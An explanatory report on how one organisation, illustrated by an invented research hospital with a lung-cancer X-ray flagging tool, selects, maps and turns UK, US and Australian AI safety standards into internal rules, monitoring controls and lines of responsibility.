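# Applying national AI safety standards across one organisation, from research to benefits

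## What a nationally agreed AI safety standard is, and the institution that has to apply it

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a document that sets out what people must do, or what a system must achieve, so that AI does not cause avoidable harm. Many organisations write their own, but a *nationally agreed standard* is one that a recognised body has adopted for a whole country or sector, whether or not the law requires its use. In the UK that body is usually the British Standards Institution (BSI), though the National Health Service (NHS) in England also issues standards for its own sector. The institutions that research, build, buy and use AI have to apply these standards, rather than the bodies that publish them. In a large institution, different people do each of those things, under different pressures.

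This report uses an invented research hospital as its example throughout. The hospital has 120 systems that contain AI. Its own staff built one of them, a tool that flags chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. The hospital takes 100,000 of these X-rays a year, and 1,000 of them show cancer. The tool flags 90% of the cancers, so it catches 900 and misses 100. It also flags 10% of the 99,000 images without cancer, which adds 9,900 false alarms. A radiologist who opens a flagged image therefore has a one-in-twelve chance of finding cancer (900 out of 10,800).

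Those figures are not enough to judge whether the tool is safe enough to use. Radiologists working alone might miss more than 100 cancers, or fewer, and 9,900 false alarms might be a nuisance or might overwhelm the department. Somebody has to decide what evidence would be enough, and with a standard, the hospital does not have to make that decision 120 separate times.

### Standards, laws, principles, guidance and policies

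BSI's *A standard for standards* (2021), the rulebook for British Standards, gives the usual definition of a standard: a document that interested parties establish by consensus, that a recognised body approves, and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A research group's private checklist, however good, does not meet this definition because nobody outside the group agreed to it or approved it.

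Unlike laws, British Standards are voluntary, except in the few cases where a regulation directly demands one. Complying with a standard gives no immunity from legal duties, and ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, forbids its drafters to make obeying the law a requirement of a standard. However, a customer can write a standard into a contract, as hospitals can with BS 30440, BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023). If a hospital buys only from suppliers whose products hold a BS 30440 certificate, suppliers that want its business have little choice but to get their products certified, even if no law requires it.

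Principles are much broader. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) lists five for AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision. It treats principles as the "what" and standards as part of the "how". No auditor could test the X-ray tool against the bare statement that AI should be safe. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the UK's national programme on responsible AI, found broad agreement on principles across Europe, the OECD and the UK, but persistent trouble putting them into daily practice, especially in fields such as healthcare.

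Guidance is advice, so a reader can depart from it without breaching a requirement. There is also a lot of it. In *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare*, Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues (2023) counted hundreds of guidance documents on safe healthcare AI, most of them about products that regulators would class as medical devices. A hospital using AI to plan staffing or beds would have found little formal guidance in them for that use.

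An internal policy binds an institution's staff because their employer issued it. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, published JSP 936 in 2024 and describes it as its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. It could take effect without agreement from anyone outside the ministry. A national standard from BSI does not assign duties to particular ward managers or data scientists, so an institution that adopts one has to turn it into its own rules before staff have to follow it.

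### How a committee agrees a standard

Procedures differ between standards bodies, but most fit the six stages in the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and later review.

Anyone can propose a standard to BSI, but they have to show that there is a broad need for it and that a range of interests is likely to support it. Developing a standard rarely takes less than a year, and BSI seldom accepts more than three years. For a standard that originates in the UK, it aims for 18 months. A committee is responsible for the text, and most of its members represent organisations such as trade associations, professional bodies, government departments, universities, unions and consumer groups. BSI tries to keep any one interest from dominating. If it cannot recruit widely, it still wants at least two parties with different interests.

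The committee then works towards consensus, which does not require unanimity. BSI considers consensus reached when the committee has made a real attempt to reconcile the arguments and no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance. On a UK-origin standard, BSI counts a member who misses the reply deadline as approving the draft. The public normally has at least 60 days to comment, and the committee must consider the comments but may reject them. If the committee cannot reach consensus, BSI can cancel the project.

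Sujan and colleagues describe how BS 30440 was developed through an extensive literature review, a panel of experts from several disciplines, two rounds of public consultation, and a group of patients and members of the public. The resulting standard has 18 assessment criteria, each with clauses that an auditor can check.

BSI reviews every published standard at least once every five years and confirms, updates or withdraws it. If it cannot find people with the expertise for a review, it usually withdraws the standard. The AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need updating or replacing more often than every five years.

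"Nationally agreed" also needs a qualification, because most British Standards began as international or European ones. The prefixes show this. BS EN ISO 9001, the example in BSI's *What is a standard?*, is a British, European and international standard. A UK committee comments and votes on these standards, but other countries can outvote it. BSI must then adopt a European standard word for word, and it adopts international ones unless it has sound reasons not to. The UK committee may explain its concerns in a foreword but may not change the requirements. A foreign supplier will probably know the same standard as the hospital, but the people who wrote it may never have considered an NHS radiology department.

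The hospital also cannot ask BSI what a clause means, because BSI leaves users to choose, apply and interpret a standard themselves and gives no individual rulings. BSI does not investigate false claims of compliance either. Independent certification firms may offer to check a claim, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses whether those firms are competent, as the AI Standards Hub explains.

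### What agreement gives, and what it leaves unproved

Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats that AI standards are meant to provide common terms, norms for governance, and measurements that people can compare. The X-ray tool shows why the terms and the measurements matter. Suppose a supplier offers a rival tool with "95% accuracy". In this hospital, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because 99,000 of the 100,000 images show no cancer. The home-built tool, which finds 900 cancers, would score 90%. The hospital cannot compare the two products until both sides agree to report cancers caught and false alarms separately, and agree on what sort of images to use.

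Comparable evidence is the basis for *assurance*, which means gathering evidence and arranging it into an argument that justifies confidence in a system. The UK government divides this work into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That slightly overstates the case, because a careful in-house test is still evidence, but outsiders have trouble judging its value if the testers also chose the standard they tested against.

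Agreement also gives a standard legitimacy. A safety lead who holds back a popular project can cite a rule that neither they nor the project team wrote, and that patients, clinicians and manufacturers had a chance to contest.

Consensus on a standard shows that informed people with different interests could accept its text, but it does not prove that the requirements work. Hardly anyone has tested whether fewer patients come to harm once hospitals follow it. Lane found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and no shared method for measuring the effect of AI standards. The effect is hard to measure partly because adoption is voluntary. Organisations that choose a standard may already be more careful than those that do not, so a simple comparison between the two groups could overstate the standard's effect.

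Hospital accreditation, in which assessors check a whole hospital against set standards, is a rough parallel with far more research behind it. *Hospital accreditation* (Lewis and Hinchcliff, 2023) covers 33 reviews, 16 of which reported on safety, with mixed and mostly inconclusive results. Some linked accreditation to fewer infections or surgical complications, but the underlying studies were often weak and could not separate the effects of accreditation from everything else going on in the hospital. Accreditation covers much more than software, and inconclusive results do not show that it is useless. Still, decades of practice have not settled whether it makes hospitals safer, so it would be rash to assume the answer for AI standards. The sensible course is to adopt a well-made standard as a starting point and keep counting missed cancers.

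### Product, process and management system

Standards also differ in what they regulate, and people can easily mistake a certificate that covers one thing for one that covers another. The requirements in the third column below are illustrative and not taken from real standards.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | A requirement for the X-ray tool | What compliance leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
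| Product | Properties or performance that a system has to reach | Flag at least a stated share of cancers | Whether staff use the tool as its builders intended |
| Process | Steps people follow to build, test or change a system | Test on images that played no part in training | Whether the test results are good enough |
| Management-system | How an organisation runs its policies, roles, risk assessments and audits | Give each of the 120 systems an owner and a yearly review | Whether any one system works well |
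| Test method | How to measure a property | Count cancers caught and false alarms separately | What score is acceptable |

A hospital could hold a valid management-system certificate while its X-ray tool missed half the cancers on a new scanner. In practice, a single standard can cover both process and product. BS 30440, for example, leads to a certificate for a product, but auditors award it on evidence of how the developer built and validated that product.

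The wording of a clause matters as much as the kind of document it appears in. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement that permits no deviation, and "should" marks a recommendation (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). Internal policies tend to use "must" where a standard would use "shall". BSI's codes of practice consist of recommendations, but a user who wants to claim compliance has to follow the relevant ones or justify a substitute that works at least as well. The recommendations in a guide are generally too loose to support any reliable claim of compliance.

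Defence procurement shows the effect that weak wording in a policy can have. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor an AI system's performance "at an appropriate rate", but says only that contract conditions "should consider" support over the system's life. CSIS finds that the policy has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. A project team could consider such support, decide against it, and still have to monitor the system without the supplier being obliged to help.

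Even a requirement worded as "shall" has no effect until someone turns it into a *control*, a specific action or safeguard that meets the requirement, with an owner and a record that it was done. For the requirement "The organisation shall monitor performance", a control could be that the lead radiographer has a radiologist re-read 200 unflagged X-rays every month, then signs and files the result.

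### Four stages, and what gets lost between them

An AI system passes through four stages in an institution like this one. In *research*, clinical academics and data scientists find out whether an idea works, usually with grant funding and the aim of publishing. In *development*, software engineers, in-house or at a supplier, work to a delivery date to turn the idea into something other people can use. In *deployment*, the clinical department and the IT team put the system to use in a particular setting and watch how it behaves, under pressure from a waiting list. *Benefits realisation* means defining, assigning, measuring and securing the gains for which the institution introduced the system. This is often the job of a finance or improvement office, which may never have met the researchers.

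The order is not strict, since a system can go back to its developers if a problem arises in use. BS 30440 has its own five phases (inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring), and Sujan and colleagues stress that these need not run in sequence. Benefits realisation is not a separate phase in the standard, although auditors look for evidence of clinical benefit.

An organisation can lose safety information at each handover, and much of that information concerns a system's limits. RAi UK notes that a system is trustworthy only within the conditions it was designed for and on data resembling its training data. If the research team left images from portable X-ray machines out of the training data, the only record may be in the methods section of a paper. Staff use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, and a radiology department that has not read the paper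 will run the tool on those patients.

Figures also get repeated without the conditions they depend on. The 90% and the 10% both depend on a threshold that the developers picked. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. The figure may appear in a business case as just "90% accurate", and whoever later adjusts the threshold to reduce the radiologists' workload may not realise that they have changed the tool's safety. People can also understand the same word differently. To a data scientist, "validation" can mean tuning a model on data held back from training, while a clinician takes it to mean that somebody has shown the model to work on patients.

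Sometimes the institution never had the information, because different organisations often make different parts of one system. Suppliers now routinely build on other companies' general-purpose models, and may be unable to explain how those models were developed. BS 30440 assumes that the supplier knows or can obtain all the relevant design information. Sujan and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that a supplier without this information would not comply unless it could build an "assurance wrapper" around the model, and that the standard did not yet deal with the problem.

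Information also has to get back from the ward to the people who can fix the tool, and RAi UK is most pessimistic about this step. It reports that many systems go into use without a clear plan for continuous evaluation, and that the field lacks sound ways of recording failures and learning from them. The white paper is based on a workshop and a review of earlier projects, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In the hospital, a radiographer might notice that the tool keeps missing tumours behind the heart and mention it to a colleague. By then, the developers could have moved on to another project, while the improvement office is measuring how many minutes radiologists save per image.

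## Choosing the standards and turning them into one set of internal rules

An institution that uses a lot of AI usually has more standards to choose from than it can sensibly follow. England's health service has two that apply to the hospital with the X-ray tool, and a supplier, research funder or overseas partner may ask about several others. The hospital has to decide which ones to follow and combine them into one rulebook where a radiographer or data scientist can find out what to do.

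### The main candidates

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international management-system standard for AI. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. Australia's version is AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 and BSI's is BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The standard is voluntary, but outside firms can certify an organisation against it.

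The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary alternative. It sorts the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. NIST is now revising it, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

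US federal agencies have firmer instructions in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget usually known as M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and keep it under human oversight. They must also give people a way to appeal, where appropriate, take feedback from users and the public, and stop using any system that falls short. The memorandum presumes that AI for patient diagnosis is high-impact, and having a human check the output is not enough to change that. A US federal hospital would therefore have to treat the X-ray tool as high-impact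 unless an official documented why it was not.

Australia has two relevant documents. The Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard is for government bodies and covers a system from design to decommissioning. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) is for any organisation that develops or deploys AI. It updates the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 and condenses that standard's ten "guardrails" into six practices, which range from deciding who is accountable to maintaining human control.

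England's two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, cover clinical risk from health IT, including AI. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes who must follow each one. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, who must manage clinical risk proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, the trained clinician who oversees the safety assessment. DCB0160 applies to the care organisations that use the systems. The hospital both built the X-ray tool and uses it, so it must follow both standards.

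The last candidate is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It applies to all ministry staff, from the first idea for a system to its disposal.

| Document | Whom it binds | Stages it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator requires it | Development, supply and use, at the level of the whole organisation | 2023 edition |
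| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | The whole life of a system | Version 1.0, under revision |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with exceptions for intelligence and national security | Development, purchase and use; most research is outside it | Issued April 2025; replaced M-24-10 |
| Australian technical standard | Written for Australian government bodies | Design to decommissioning | Published 2025 |
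| Guidance for AI Adoption | Nobody | Development and deployment | October 2025; replaced the 2024 voluntary standard |
| DCB0129 | Makers of health IT in England | Design to delivery | Version 4.2, from 2018; under review |
| DCB0160 | Health and care organisations in England | Deployment and use | Version 3.2, from 2018; under review |
| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence staff | Research to disposal | Version 1.1, from November 2024; review due every two years |

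No single document covers everything the hospital does. The documents differ most on research and benefits. OMB excludes basic and applied research from M-25-21 unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. The Ministry of Defence includes research at every level of technical maturity. A hospital that followed OMB's rule would have to decide when a research project on chest X-rays became a project to build a tool for its own wards, and researchers may not notice when that happens.

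Benefits get much less attention than harms. The DCB standards deal with clinical risk, so a system could meet both without saving anyone time. The hospital can fill that gap with requirements from elsewhere. OMB requires an agency's impact assessment to state the expected benefit, using metrics or other analysis, compared with how the agency already works. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to link their business targets to measures of system performance.

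The European Union's harmonised standards matter if the hospital supplies its tool to a hospital in the EU. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act, but only once the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies drafting these standards, missed their original 2025 deadline. If a supplier claims to follow one, the hospital should check that it is listed, because following a draft doesn't give the product this presumption.

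### England's change from "have regard" to "must comply"

The two DCB standards get their legal force from the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Under the Act's original wording, a health body had to "have regard to" a published information standard. In English public law, this means the body must take the standard seriously and may depart from it only with good reason.

According to NHS England, Parliament has since amended the Act twice. The first amendment, which took effect on 7 July 2025, changed the duty to "must comply". The second, which took effect on 5 February 2026, allows standards to bind IT providers as well. Neither has yet changed the duty attached to DCB0129 and DCB0160, so health bodies must still have regard to the 2018 versions. NHS England thinks future revisions are likely to use the stronger powers.

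Two NHS England sources can give a different impression. *Clinical risk management standards* describes compliance with both standards as mandatory under the 2012 Act, and *Review of digital clinical safety standards* calls it required. The review's supporting information is a better guide because it gives the amendments and their dates and explains which versions they affect.

The hospital should write its rules as if the duty to comply already applied. This adds little work, since a hospital that departs from the standards today should already have a written reason. It should also write DCB0129 into its contracts with suppliers. The power to bind IT providers directly now exists, but until a revised standard is issued under it, a contract is the more reliable way to hold a supplier to the requirements.

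A new mandatory standard also has to go through a set procedure. The government consulted on the procedure, and its response, *Information standards for health and adult social care in England*, records that 96.2% of respondents wanted ministers or NHS England to be required to take advice before preparing a standard. IT providers, whom the new power affects most, were the largest group to reply, with 38 of the 111 responses.

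NHS England began its review of the standards' content with 11 focus groups of manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and industry experts, held between January and July 2025. Every group found important gaps, and AI governance was among them. The groups also wanted the standards to cover complex interactions between systems, work that spans organisations, digital inclusion and modern software development. They asked for stronger requirements on monitoring after a system goes live. All of them wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace the two NHS standards.

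The list of gaps is more persuasive than the unanimous support. Clinical safety officers owe their jobs to these standards, and established manufacturers have already paid to meet them, so neither group had much reason to ask for them to be abolished. But they had no obvious reason to invent problems with AI. NHS England also agrees that the current standards do not adequately cover the risks of machine learning or of "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes.

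A public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026. According to HTN, a health technology news site, the survey asked whether NHS England should adopt alternative risk management standards, whether the DCB pair should apply to medical devices, and whether to add cybersecurity requirements. NHS England has promised a report with proposals for the revision but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The hospital therefore has to fill the AI gap itself for now and expect to redo some of the work.

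### Selecting the standards and mapping their clauses

The hospital first lists every standard that a statute, regulator or contract obliges it to follow or consider, and puts them all in the rulebook. These are the two DCB standards. Next, it checks which standards are normally used in its sector. The X-ray tool probably counts as a medical device, and the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* describes ISO 14971 as the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including AI. Finally, the hospital works out its role for each system. Its own staff built the X-ray tool, so they do the manufacturer's work under DCB0129. For a system that the hospital bought, the supplier does that work and the hospital asks to see the results.

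One more document should be enough to fill the gap this leaves on AI itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is the better choice if partners or customers want a certificate. If nobody does, the Australian guidance is a reasonable substitute, since the National Artificial Intelligence Centre aligned it with both ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, and it is free to read. Adopting both would mostly add paperwork. M-25-21 and JSP 936 do not bind an English hospital unless it takes on work for a US agency or the Ministry of Defence, but it can borrow a well-written clause from either.

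The next step is to map the clauses in a spreadsheet, with a row for each subject, such as training, testing or incident reporting, and a column for each standard. Each cell contains the exact words of the clause, with its number and version. The exact words matter because "must" and "should" lead to different rules. A summary is quicker to write but tends to leave out the condition at the end of the sentence.

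Published mappings, usually called crosswalks, can save some of this work. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre supplies one that shows where each part of the 2024 standard went in the 2025 guidance. A crosswalk usually shows that two clauses cover the same subject, but a person has to check whether their requirements match. For example, OMB wants someone in the agency who did not work on development to review the impact assessment of every high-impact system. The Australian guidance calls for an independent review, internal or external, of testing methods and results for general-purpose AI and for uses that need enhanced practices. A crosswalk could put these in the same row, but a reviewer who read only the impact assessment would not have met the Australian guidance.

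Where the clauses match, the hospital writes one control to satisfy them all. If one is stricter, the control follows it. For example, the American clause calls for periodic training specific to the system, while the Australian one calls for people to understand the system's capabilities, its limitations, how it fails and when to step in. A yearly session on the X-ray tool could meet both if it covered known weaknesses, such as images from portable machines. Each control should belong to a post, not a committee, and its record should be good enough to convince someone who was not there. For training, a short test on when to ignore the tool is better evidence of learning than a signed attendance list.

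Some rows will have an empty cell, and others will contain clauses that disagree. The hospital should record these gaps and disagreements instead of quietly settling them. For example, the documents differ on what counts as AI. OMB excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, while the Ministry of Defence includes "expert systems", which work largely that way, among the approaches that people often class as AI. Suppose the hospital has an alarm that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, whenever a patient's temperature and heart rate pass fixed limits. The alarm is AI under the Ministry of Defence document and possibly ordinary software under OMB's. The hospital can adopt the wider definition, because DCB0160 covers health IT whether or not it contains AI, and a patient whom the alarm misses is in the same danger either way.

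The spreadsheet also makes changes to the standards easier to handle. The Australian standard lasted 13 months before it was replaced. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which adds contract terms for large language models, will lapse two years after its issue unless OMB's director decides otherwise. When NIST finishes its revision, any mapping to version 1.0 will need to be checked again. An institution with a spreadsheet can find the affected rows, and can leave staff instructions alone if the underlying control is still adequate. If it had copied external clauses straight into its policies, it would have to search every policy for them.

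### One clause, from two texts to a rule

Monitoring after release is worth working through in full because the English focus groups thought their standards were weak on it. The hospital can take the wording for its monitoring rules from M-25-21 and the Australian guidance.

OMB's M-25-21 requires "testing and periodic human review" where feasible, to find adverse effects on a system's performance and security, including possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, the data or the context of use. Agencies must then implement and document suitable remedies.

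The National Artificial Intelligence Centre divides the subject into five clauses. Under the first, organisations should track measures "relevant to the identified risks". They should also define the monitoring, including human oversight, before the system goes into use, have a response ready for foreseeable problems, and hold regular reviews with experts and other interested people. The remaining clause covers linking business targets to system performance.

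The two texts fit together well. The Australian one is better on what to prepare in advance, while the American one is clearer about what might change. Neither could go straight into a rulebook, because nobody can check "periodic", "regular", "relevant" or "where feasible" without first deciding what they mean. The hospital has to supply a frequency, a limit and a name:

Before a system goes into use, its owner must record what they will measure, how often, what result will trigger action and who can switch the system off. The owner must take each measurement on time, and again after any change to the system, its data or its setting. If a result triggers action, the owner must tell the clinical safety officer within one working day. The officer must decide within two more working days whether the system stays on, and record the reasons in the hazard log. Once a year, the owner must review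 the measures with staff who use the system and, if it affects patients, with patients.

The hazard log is the running record of ways a system could cause harm, how likely and severe each one is, and what the hospital is doing about it. The rule is the same for all 120 systems, and each system has its own entry. This is the one for the X-ray tool:

| Item | Entry for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|
| Owner | Lead radiographer |
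| Weekly measure | Share of all images that the tool flags |
| Weekly trigger | Below 8.5% or above 13% |
| Quarterly measure | Share of newly confirmed lung cancers that the tool failed to flag on the patient's X-ray |
| Quarterly trigger | Above 14% |
| Who can switch it off | The consultant radiologist on duty |
| Evidence | Dated counts, the list of cases behind them, and any decision in the hazard log |

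The control suggested earlier, in which a radiologist re-reads 200 unflagged images a month, would be easy to audit, but the hospital would learn very little from it. The tool leaves 89,200 images a year unflagged, and 100 of them show cancer. A radiologist who re-read 2,400 of the unflagged images in a year would expect to find about three missed cancers. If the tool started to miss twice as many, the radiologist would find about five, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

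Starting from the confirmed cancers works better. The hospital confirms about 250 in a quarter. If we assume one X-ray per patient, a tool that catches 90% of cancers would have missed about 25 of them. Chance alone would push the miss rate above the 14% trigger, or 35 missed cancers, in about 2% of quarters, so false alarms would be rare. If the tool's true miss rate doubled to 20%, the measured rate would exceed the trigger in about 99% of quarters. If it rose only to 15%, the measured rate would exceed the trigger in about two-thirds of quarters, and the hospital might want a lower trigger if it considers that too slow. The count leaves out cancers that nobody has found yet, which makes the tool look somewhat better than it is.

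The weekly measure is quicker but cruder. The tool normally flags 10.8% of images, about 208 a week. If the patients and the number of images stay much the same, the share will rarely go outside the limits by chance. A new scanner or a changed threshold might push it outside them within days, long before anyone could count missed cancers. But the weekly measure could not replace the quarterly one, because a tool that missed an extra 100 cancers a year would flag only two fewer images a week, too small a change to notice.

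An auditor can now test the rule by choosing a quarter, asking for the list of confirmed cancers and repeating the count. The rule does not cover all of the American clause, because neither measure would reveal a security weakness or a breach of privacy. The hospital records this gap and writes a second control for its security and privacy staff, because the lead radiographer, who is responsible for the first rule, could not check for these problems.

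### One rulebook or many

A single rulebook lets the organisation compare systems and move staff between departments without retraining them in the rules. It also stops a department under pressure from setting itself an easier test. RDaSH, the NHS trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, for example, has one clinical risk management system that covers both DCB0129 and DCB0160, and it uses existing procedures and governance wherever practical. In an organisation that both makes and uses software, a single system avoids having two teams write separate hazard assessments that nobody compares.

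The argument against uniform rules is that the same rule can be excessive for one system and inadequate for another. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives the example of an algorithm that suggests when to reorder stock, where the usual harm is a late delivery or some wasted money. Quarterly case reviews would be unnecessary for that system. If staff have to do them anyway, they will soon fill in the form without thinking, and they may carry that habit to the X-ray tool.

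Both the defence and the American documents allow for local differences but require people to account for them. The Ministry of Defence wants its directive applied in proportion to the maturity and nature of the AI. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, but must assess and manage the extra risk. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system after a written risk assessment, but only if the practice would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer may not delegate that decision, and must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, as far as the law allows, ensure that the agency publishes a summary.

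A US agency can run a pilot without meeting all the minimum practices if the pilot is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency lets people opt out where possible and still applies the practices where practicable. The hospital could copy this arrangement but should add an end date, because pilots that staff find useful tend to continue.

Even with these safeguards, local interpretation can exempt a system from the rules altogether. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports advice from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The office said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality checks before an offer, probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management. Yet M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact.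 The two positions can be consistent, because AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But someone has to judge what counts as "principal", and a manager who wants to avoid the extra work has a reason to decide that the AI merely helps. The hospital would face the same argument over the X-ray tool, because a radiologist looks at every flagged image, so someone outside the department should make that judgement.

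The best arrangement is probably the one in the monitoring rule, where the same questions apply to every system and the numbers are set locally. The stock algorithm's owner could measure late orders once a year, in an hour. A department may choose its own limits, with the clinical safety officer's agreement, but it must set some. Agreeing 120 sets of limits is still a lot of work, so the hospital should start with the systems that could do the most harm.

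The organisation also has to decide how far its rules should prescribe a method. NHS England's specifications set the requirements and the criteria for meeting them. Users decide how to meet them, and separate guidance suggests possible approaches. A flexible rule can stay the same when technology changes, and it lets a specialist choose a better method than the people who wrote the rule thought of. But it relies on having a specialist. A small clinic with no data scientist may get more help from an instruction to count particular cases on the first Monday of each month.

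Australian survey results suggest that many organisations agree with broad statements about ethical AI without putting them into practice. The *Responsible AI Index* for 2025, which the National Artificial Intelligence Centre cites, found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, while 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Confidence had also fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. The survey cannot show that vague wording caused the gap, since shortages of money and staff could explain much of it. However, most of the industry figures the centre consulted asked for more accessible guidance that was easier to act on.

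The English focus groups wanted what NHS England calls "more selective prescription", with tighter requirements for high-risk areas and more freedom elsewhere. That is a sound principle, but the hospital can also vary how strict it is by type of requirement. It should set the deadline, the owner and the evidence for every system, since these requirements go out of date slowly. It should prescribe the method only where a mistake could seriously hurt someone and experts broadly agree on how to do the work. Counting missed cancers meets both conditions, but testing a chatbot that answers patients' questions may meet only the first. A detailed method for testing the chatbot written today could be out of date within a year.

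### Signs that the rulebook is failing

Duplicate forms are usually the first sign that the standards haven't been combined into one set of rules. The team behind the X-ray tool might list the same hazards once for DCB0129 and again for ISO 14971, in two documents with different scores. After a few months, someone corrects one document and forgets the other. The Ministry of Defence tells its organisations to adapt their existing governance instead of creating duplicate processes. The hospital can check whether it has done this by following one project and counting how often the team enters the same fact.

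Confusion over timing is a related problem. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that US guidance on AI, on top of existing procurement rules, could be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate. They had particular trouble working out when in a purchase to carry out the risk and impact assessments. If the hospital's buyers do not know whether the assessment comes before or after the contract, some of them will do it afterwards, when changes are expensive. The internal rules should therefore state, for each control, which decision cannot go ahead without it.

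Untestable rules are hard to spot because people rarely complain about them. A rule such as "Staff must monitor AI systems appropriately" causes no extra work and no arguments. A simple check is to give two people the same rule and the same system's records, then ask each separately whether the department complied. If they disagree, the rule needs a number, a date or a clearer verb. It is best to do this before the rule takes effect, since staff who have worked under a vague rule for years may see a precise one as an accusation.

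Finally, a standard can be older than the technology it covers. The current DCB versions date from 2018, and NHS England notes that developers have since moved from building a system in one long sequence towards small, frequent updates. A hospital that expects a new safety assessment before each release may need one every fortnight, and staff will either delay useful fixes or sign without reading. Repeated requests for an exception to the same rule are a good warning that the rule is out of date. When a third team asks to skip a step, the owner of the rulebook should check whether the step still makes sense rather than wait for the national revision.

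## Deciding who is responsible and how much time they need

The monitoring rule for the X-ray tool creates work for a lead radiographer, a duty radiologist and a clinical safety officer. As well as naming an owner for each system, the hospital has to decide who can overrule whom, and whether these people have enough hours to do the work the rulebook requires across all 120 systems.

### Three ways to divide the work

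The hospital could have one central office approve every system and every significant change. Few people understand both clinical risk and machine learning, and a central office would make those who do available to every department. They would notice if a supplier's software failed in two places for the same reason. If three departments wanted the same dictation tool, the office could assess the common parts once. Its staff would also have no stake in any one project's deadline.

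Checking updates centrally creates a queue. If each of the 120 systems is updated every month and each update takes an hour to check, the office has 1,440 hours of work a year, nearly a full-time post, before it looks at anything new. Central staff are also less likely to know how people use a system in practice, such as which patients the radiographers X-ray on portable machines.

Alternatively, each department could be responsible for its own systems. Radiology staff know their scanners and patients, can decide about a small change in an afternoon, and are affected by the result. But a hospital with 1.3 full-time safety posts and ten departments could give each department only about four hours of expert time a week. Decisions would also be less independent, because the head of radiology who lobbied for the X-ray tool would also decide whether it was safe enough.

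England's health service works somewhat like this on a national scale, since each NHS trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, is responsible for the systems it uses. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety problems in England, reported in May 2026, after examining electronic prescribing systems, that existing arrangements provide no national oversight or enforcement of digital safety standards. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, trusts also interpret the clinical safety officer's duties differently. The departments of one hospital share a chief executive, so they should differ less in how they apply the standards, but only if the chief executive checks how each department applies them.

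An arrangement between these two has a central team that writes the rules, trains people and makes the hardest decisions, and a named officer in each department who applies the rules there. People close to the work can still make ordinary decisions quickly, and every department has to answer the same questions. The officers' independence depends on whom they report to. This arrangement needs competent people both at the centre and in the departments, and they have to talk to each other.

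The US Department of Defense has struggled to staff and coordinate its work on responsible AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), by the US government's auditors at GAO, describes a central office that writes guidance on responsible AI and components, such as the military services, that carry it out. The components designated or hired their responsible AI leads early on, but the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports, from the same audit, that the council that coordinates the components did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told the auditors that they had run into problems in those months that collaboration would have eased.

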